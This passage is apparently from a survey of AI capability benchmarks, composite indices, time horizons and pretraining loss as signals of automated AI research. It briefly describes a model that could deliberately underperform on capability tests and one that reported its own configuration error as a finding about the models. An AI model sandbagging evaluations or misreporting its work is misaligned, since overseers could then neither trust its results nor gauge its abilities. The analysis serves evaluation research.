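A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% to 40% of a competition, while surpassing a paper is more like winning the competition by a clear margin. The NatureBench runs also lasted eight hours instead of 24. The lower numbers in the last column therefore don't show that science is two or three times as hard for these agents.

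#### From separate skills to a whole project

The research institute Ai2 runs AstaBench, which tests AI research assistants on separate skills and on complete projects. In its spring update, Ai2 (2026) found that GPT-5.5 came within 5.1 points of Claude Opus 4.7 overall and led several categories, but did less well at carrying a project from start to finish. Good results in coding and data analysis, the skills closest to those MLE-bench tests, were therefore not enough to predict how the model would handle a whole project.

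### Medal order compared with index order

If MLE-bench and the composite indices both reflect general capability, they should rank models similarly. The controlled study is the best source of medal rates for testing this because it held the hardware and time limit fixed, but its ranking of models depends on the harness.

| Harness | Models in order of medal rate |
|---|---|
| Malena | GLM 5.2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemma 4 31B |
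| AiScientist | Kimi K3, GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemma 4 31B |
| MLEvolve | Kimi K3, GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemma 4 31B |
| Arbor (without Gemma) | Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM 5.2 |

Brilliantov and colleagues didn't compare these results with the Artificial Analysis or Epoch index, so we don't know how closely either index's ranking matches the medal rankings. An index gives each model one value and so ranks the models in one order, which cannot match all four rows of the table. The order that fits best is Kimi K3, GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemma 4 31B. It matches the AiScientist and MLEvolve rankings and reverses one pair of models in each of the other two harnesses.

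Even a perfect match would be weak evidence. A random ranking of four models would match a given order about 4% of the time (1 in 24), and would match it or differ by only one swap of neighbours about 17% of the time. Gemma is also much smaller than the others, so almost any test of ability would put it last, which leaves only three models to compare. *RSI Arena* (2026), a study with ten models, warns that even with that many, a rank correlation below 0.65 could arise by chance.

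Larger differences in ability probably show up in both MLE-bench and composite index rankings. On the official MLE-bench leaderboard, R&D-Agent did better with o3 than with o1-preview, and better still with GPT-5. OpenAI released the three models in that order, and an index of general capability would likely rank them the same way. This pattern is little help in comparing models released in the same month.

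### Whether models can judge research

A researcher who can test only a few ideas needs to recognise the promising ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures this skill with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements the researchers held with strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals scored at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs in which one proposal was supposed to be clearly better.

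Human researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance. With 92 pairs, guessing has a standard error of about five percentage points, and almost all the models scored within two standard errors of chance. If ten models guessed independently, the best would score about 58% on average, so Fable 5's result is barely evidence that it has any judgement of this kind.

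There are good reasons not to read too much into the gap between models and people. Fable 5 agreed with researchers on 69% of 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it agreed with them on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that neither people nor models could form a considered opinion, since people spent about ten minutes on a proposal and models used few tokens and no web search.

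The labels are researchers' opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time.

#### Comparing proposals with later research

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' research proposals with papers published in 2026, rather than asking people which of two ideas they prefer. Six models read the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. They took up many of the same topics and general methods as human researchers, but rarely arrived at the same concrete approach.

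Strong original ideas are unlikely to explain why the proposals failed to match next year's papers. Experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success, and those with ideas that no human paper shared did worst. However, the reviewers were again only predicting success.

#### Evidence that agents can do better than researchers

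Results look very different when agents can measure whether an idea works. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten measurable faults in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce each fault without harming the model's general abilities. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks.

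The agents' best methods beat the researchers' ideas. According to Chen and colleagues, the improvements also carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, to longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Many MLS-Bench submissions failed to carry over to new settings, so this is a stronger result than a high score on the original tests would be.

The comparison uses the agents' strongest methods, so it shows what a company could get by running agents and keeping their best work, not the quality of a typical idea. Anthropic also cautions that its behavioural tests are only proxies for real misconduct, and that nobody has tested whether the gains persist after extensive further training.

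This study and TASTE are compatible. Agents that can try many ideas and measure the results don't need to recognise a good one in advance. Recognising one matters more when agents can run only a few experiments, or when no benchmark captures the goal. In those cases, it is less clear how far success at Kaggle-style work carries over to research.

*RSI Arena* gives an example of a goal that the benchmark left out. Ten agents each trained a base language model, and people rated the results. The instructions didn't mention safety. StrongREJECT, a safety test, scores a model higher the more its answers would help with a harmful request. The models trained by Gemini, Grok and Muse agents scored 43.6, 34.4 and 31.4, compared with 16.9 for the base model. They refused 54% to 64% of harmful requests, while a version trained by NVIDIA refused 99%. Other agents' models did better, and seven of the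 ten models carried less risk than NVIDIA's on a second safety test, though one did so partly by refusing many harmless requests.

### How developers use MLE-bench in safety assessments

OpenAI reported results on 30 MLE-bench competitions in its GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's safety tests. A developer can learn more from a low medal rate than from a high one. An agent that can't train an ordinary predictive model is unlikely to automate AI research, unless its harness is holding it back. Winning medals in most competitions shows that an agent can train such models, but the agent may still be unable to choose a worthwhile research problem.

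MLE-bench has become less useful for ruling out danger now that medal rates have passed 60%. The faulty competitions add to the problem, because a leaked answer could make a model look closer to a danger threshold than it is, and a task with missing data could make it look further away.

Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5 relied partly on the trend in a composite capability score. Tracking this trend is a way to detect the effect of automated research without testing each skill separately. If agents were greatly speeding up AI development, new models should improve faster than the earlier trend predicts, whether the agents contributed ideas, judgement or only engineering.

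The drawback is delay, because agents' contributions affect the index only after they have gone into a finished model and evaluators have tested it. A company could therefore have automated much of its research before the trend changed. More computing power or more human researchers could also make the trend faster. Tests of agents at work can give an earlier warning, but they need to include more than competition problems.

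Any such test also depends on the model performing as well as it can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes cases in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. The card discusses this as part of alignment, but the same behaviour could affect a capability test. If a model deliberately did badly on MLE-bench, its low medal rate would reassure the developer without showing that the model lacked ability.

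## Whether a composite index predicts performance on other work

Most people who consult a composite index want to know something it doesn't measure directly, such as how well a model would do their company's accounts or how capable next year's models will be. The index helps them only if it predicts results that weren't used to calculate it. Each kind of prediction needs its own evidence. An index might correctly predict which of two models will do better at accounting without showing whether the better one gets 30% or 90% of the work right. It might also track the pace of AI progress over several years but fail to predict which of two models released in the same month is better.

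A model's index value can't predict its score on a task unless the task's difficulty is known. By Epoch's formula, a model at 169 should score about 99% on ARC-AGI and 87% on WeirdML, because Epoch has already estimated the difficulty and slope of both tests. A new task has no such estimates. Mantell and Stewart give the example of GPT-6 Astra, which has an index value of 169 and won 98% of its runs in the strategy video game Slay the Spire at the base difficulty but 17% at the hardest. Predicting a score on new work therefore requires trying at least a few models on it first.

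### Predicting scores on unseen tasks

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested how well a model's answers to a few questions predict its results elsewhere. They gave 65 models the same 109,564 questions, which cover 163 tasks from 27 datasets in fields such as mathematics, coding and business.

The researchers split the models at random into 55 for training and ten for testing, and repeated this 20 times. Their program had every answer from the training models. For each test model, it used questions from some of the tasks to predict scores on others. After each answer, it updated its estimate of the model's abilities and selected the next question to reduce the remaining uncertainty. Its predictions for 112 unseen tasks were off by an average of less than seven percentage points after 16 questions and less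 than six after 128.

This is good evidence that different tests draw on shared abilities, since a handful of answers on some subjects would otherwise reveal little about the rest. But the program didn't use a single index value. It estimated a general ability and three more specific strengths:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (g + s₁k₁ + s₂k₂ + s₃k₃ − d)))

Here g is the model's general ability, each s is one of its specific strengths, and each k is how much the question depends on that strength. As in Epoch's formula, d is the difficulty and a is the slope. Suppose two models both have a g of 0.5, so an index of g alone would rate them equal, but one has an s₁ of 1 and the other an s₁ of −1. On a question with a k₁ of 0.8, a difficulty of 0, a slope of 1 and no dependence on the other strengths, the first model has a 79% chance of answering correctly and the second a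 43% chance.

The extra dimensions helped less when the program had little data. When it chose all its questions in advance, a version with only one ability did about as well as the version with several, up to 32 questions. The version with several abilities had a clearer advantage when it could adapt its questions to each model. With 1,024 questions chosen in advance, a separate regression for each task did better than either version.

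An average error of seven points is small enough to predict a score usefully but often too large to rank two models. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 8.8 points. If the errors for two models are also independent, a model with a predicted lead of five points is actually better only about 66% of the time, while one with a lead of 20 points is better about 95% of the time. The real odds may be somewhat better, because a task that is unexpectedly hard for one model is probably hard for the other too. Some of the error also comes from noise in the measured scores. The researchers checked each prediction against 128 questions, so on a task with a true score of 50%, even a perfect prediction would miss the measured score by about 3.5 points on average.

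The 112 tasks were new only in a limited sense. The program had no answers to them from the ten test models, but it had all the answers from the other 55, which showed how difficult each question was. A company with an unfamiliar kind of work has no such record. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. A preliminary check by Krumdick and colleagues suggests the results apply to these models too. However, questions with short answers are very different from a week of office work.

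### Office and professional work

The leading models in Epoch AI's October 2026 test of office tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee, but Hong and colleagues report that Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A model can score 65% despite an error like this because the rest of the report still earns credit under the rubric, even though the error may make the report worthless to the person who has to use it.

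Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the index at about 174. Hong found that none of the six met the standard for employees. The best index value had risen by five points since October, but a person still had to correct the work before it could be used.

Progress on the index may still have practical effects. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once models can do them keeps the test difficult, but the results then understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do. A model could also improve a great deal without a visible change in the number of acceptable results.

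The Remote Labor Index is a set of paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports similar progress between generations of models, with the newest automating substantially more of these projects than their predecessors. A general index would have predicted the direction of this change, but the models' release dates would have too.

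#### When a narrower index predicts better

The order of two leading models often depends on the type of work. Soon after Astra's release, Lee compared Epoch's general and specialised values in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| General | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Someone choosing a programming agent by the general index would have picked Astra, while the software index favoured Fable.

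*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) later tested new models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but, like its predecessor, did badly at software engineering. The Epoch index scored GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 about equally, so it did not show this weakness. Epoch's software values for the previous models would have predicted it better.

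One correct forecast about a successor model is weak evidence. If GDPx divides its tasks evenly, each field has only about 19 tasks, so a poor result in one field could be partly bad luck. Kan and colleagues chose the fields in which they expect the best AI models to be most valuable, and left out government and real estate, so a high rank on GDPx is more relevant to a chip designer than to an estate agent.

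### Comparing the index with METR's time horizons

When the Epoch index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. A gain of 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. This is fairly close to METR's own results for models released since 2024, whose time horizons have doubled about every 3.5 months.

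The agreement is weaker evidence that the index can forecast time horizons, because the conversion of five points per doubling came from many of the same models. A real test would be to fix the conversion, calculate the time horizons of later models from their index values, and compare them with METR's measurements.

The results in Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give good reason to expect the conversion to change. Fithian re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for AI hardly increased between about two and 30 minutes, but rose much more steadily for longer tasks. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

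If the index measures ability consistently, doubling a model's time horizon should require more index points above 30 minutes than below. A conversion based on both ranges would then overestimate the newest models' time horizons.

The horizons also depend on uncertain estimates of how long people take to do the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included that uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Comparing the index with METR's measure is therefore more reliable for the pace of progress than for the exact length of task a model can do.

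The doubling time could still be wrong, because ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks. If they did, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they would be for the people who did the easier tasks, and the measured horizons would grow too slowly.

### Whether different indices agree

The capability scale in *The Price of Intelligence* correlates closely with the Epoch index (0.93), but also with release date (0.88). If the Epoch index has the same correlation with release date, the correlation that remains after removing the effect of date is

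(0.93 − 0.88²) / (1 − 0.88²) ≈ 0.69

The two scales would then still tend to rank the same models as good for their age, but much less consistently than the original figure suggests. With a correlation of 0.69, many models released at about the same time could be ordered differently on the two scales.

The Epoch and Artificial Analysis indices gave similar orders for four leading models in autumn 2026.

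| Model | Epoch index | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 174 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (October) | 169 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 169 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 166 | 50 |

Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by more than Opus leads Gemini on the Epoch index, but by slightly less on the Artificial Analysis index. A buyer could therefore reach different conclusions about whether Gemini is close to the leaders, depending on which index they use.

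Two indices can also agree because they share a flaw. If a developer trains a model heavily on mathematics and command-line tasks, the model's score will rise on every index that includes such tests, whether or not the model improves at other work. Contamination has the same effect when two indices use the same public benchmark. Agreement is more convincing when the indices use different questions, formats and graders.

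Large differences between models depend less on the choice of index than small ones do. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used the Epoch index to measure how outdated the models in academic studies are. In 12,668 papers, the median gap between the tested model and the best one available at the time was 10.45 points. That is about nine months of progress at the current pace, and more than three times the October gap between Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Another reasonable index would probably also show that the papers tested models weaker than the best available.

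The size of the gap is less certain. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text gave the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index value, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The choice of papers and dates changes the result by a factor of three, which may be more than switching to another index would.

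Gringras and Salahshoor also found that the gap grows by 4.07 points a year. The gap can grow even if researchers aren't getting slower, because the same delay produces a larger gap when models improve faster. If papers always tested models nine months behind the best, the gap would be about 5 points when progress was 7 points a year and 10.5 points when it was 14.

Chatbot Arena ratings and the Artificial Analysis index serve as additional scales. Both are reasonable checks on whether the tested models were behind, but the Artificial Analysis index is a poor check on whether the gap is growing, because scores from different versions of the index don't form a trend.

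### Whether the index can detect faster progress

A forecast of the pace of progress can be wrong even if the index ranks every model correctly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested several descriptions of the trend by how well they predicted later results. It used four measures: the Epoch index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML.

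For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves to the data up to a certain date. The simplest was a straight line, and the steepest was a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. They compared each curve's predictions with the next six months of results, added the next result to the data, and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than checking which curve best fits all the data, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

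Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, described them best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the study couldn't determine the exact rate of growth.

Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration. The test allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, so it may not reward the skills that developers have recently focused on. However, the data included only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect.

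The three measures that agree are not independent. OTIS Mock AIME contributes to both the mathematics index and the main Epoch index, and all three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming. Companies can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check. The acceleration is probably real for mathematics and coding, but the study gives little reason to expect the same pace in a field like graphic design.

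#### The November 2026 record

Fable 5.2 raised the record on the Epoch index by five points about two months after GPT-6 Astra's release. At 14 points a year, two months would add a little more than two points, so the new record was nearly three points higher than expected from the last one.

The November surprise is too small to show that progress has sped up again. Astra's score had already risen three points, from Lee's figure of 166 to 169 in October, although the model had not changed. Fable 5.1's had risen two points. Recalculating the index can therefore move a model's score by as much as the November surprise.

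*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes using its scale to detect an acceleration in AI progress, but an acceleration would take some months to show up clearly because each value on the scale is uncertain. In September, Claude Fable 5's interval implied a standard error of about two points. If progress suddenly doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, new models would pull ahead of the old trend by about 1.2 points a month. The difference would take more than three months to reach two standard errors, even with no uncertainty about the old trend.

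#### One industry trend or several company trends

The record line combines several companies' progress, which can make its changes hard to interpret. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that the acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose models dominated the top of the index at the time. The pace of Anthropic's models did not change that year, but it also roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up.

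On this account, each company sped up once, at a different time, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's later acceleration could have come from the same shift to large-scale training of reasoning models that OpenAI made earlier. Many people attribute it instead to Anthropic's use of AI agents in its own research. The difference matters because a new training method gives a limited gain, whereas better research agents could help build even better ones.

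The data on individual companies are sparse, as nostalgebraist acknowledges, so this reading is not certain. But it shows why a steeper record line alone isn't enough evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

### Anthropic's internal version of the index

Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch index, called the AECI, which can include models it hasn't released. A company can test all its models under the same conditions and doesn't have to wait for outside evaluators, so an internal index could show a change sooner than a public one. But outsiders can't check the scores or recalculate the index.

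In spring 2026, people were already debating whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos had broken the trend. Epoch had not published an official value for the model when Todd examined the question in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, so the discussion relied on outside estimates. Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

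METR later studied the question with access to confidential information. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a chart of the internal index, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even publishing all of it might not have settled the question.

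A single jump is hard to distinguish from a lasting change of pace. METR argues that there was not only a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart without its trend lines and with different groups of models, and found that a jump with the Mythos models fits the data quite well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep afterwards.

This is hard to settle with so few models. Suppose one company gains 4.5 points at once from a larger model and then continues at 14 points a year, while another speeds up to 23 points a year. After six months, both have gained 11.5 points. After a year, the first has gained 18.5 and the second 23. That 4.5-point difference is only a little more than the margin of error for one leading model on the public index.

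The chart may also contain fewer independent results than it appears to. Two unnamed models have the same dates as public ones and scores that differ from theirs by 1.6 to 1.7 points, so dprkay suspects they are versions of those public models. At the trend of 29 points a year that dprkay uses, this difference equals about three weeks of progress.

A pace of 29 points a year would be about twice the public trend of 14. But the two numbers are comparable only if a point means the same on both scales, and the internal index may use different benchmarks. The internal trend also tracks one company, while the public trend follows whichever company is leading.

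### What pretraining loss measures

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of progress that doesn't depend on benchmarks at all. Pretraining loss shows how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the same quantity as log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the correct next token)

where N is the number of tokens in the text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. At 60%, it would be 0.51. Lower is better.

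In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same text from its own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

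*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons and METR's own composite index, the MCI. Neither the MCI nor the Epoch index departs from its trend as OpenAI's loss does, according to Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

In 2024, by contrast, the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast when reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's loss kept falling at the same slow rate. This makes sense if the two measures reflect different stages of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A company can therefore make a model much better at mathematics in that later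 stage without changing the loss of its base model.

Techkoll reports that METR has proposed a more specific explanation for the difference in 2026, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but on a benchmark a model can often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. If a new base model predicts text much better but gains less from this reasoning than older models did, its benchmark scores will rise by less than expected from its loss. METR published this as a hypothesis in a research note, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

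The change in loss may also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem in early 2026, which let it apply two years of accumulated research, and more computing power, within a few months. Gw doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks METR should have included this as the default explanation. If it is correct, the rapid fall in loss will slow once OpenAI has caught up, and is weak evidence about whether AI agents are accelerating research.

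Loss may not predict performance on other work either. OpenAI measured it on its own code, so a model could improve on that code without improving as much on legal documents or conversations. It is also unclear how many index points a given fall in loss should produce, so a sevenfold increase in one measure doesn't imply the same increase in the other.

These differences matter because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits. A company would not go beyond a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve in response, but warns that limits based on loss have drawbacks. A limit based only on loss would have missed the acceleration of 2024, when reasoning models quickly improved benchmark results, while one based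 only on the Epoch index would have missed the change in OpenAI's pretraining in early 2026.
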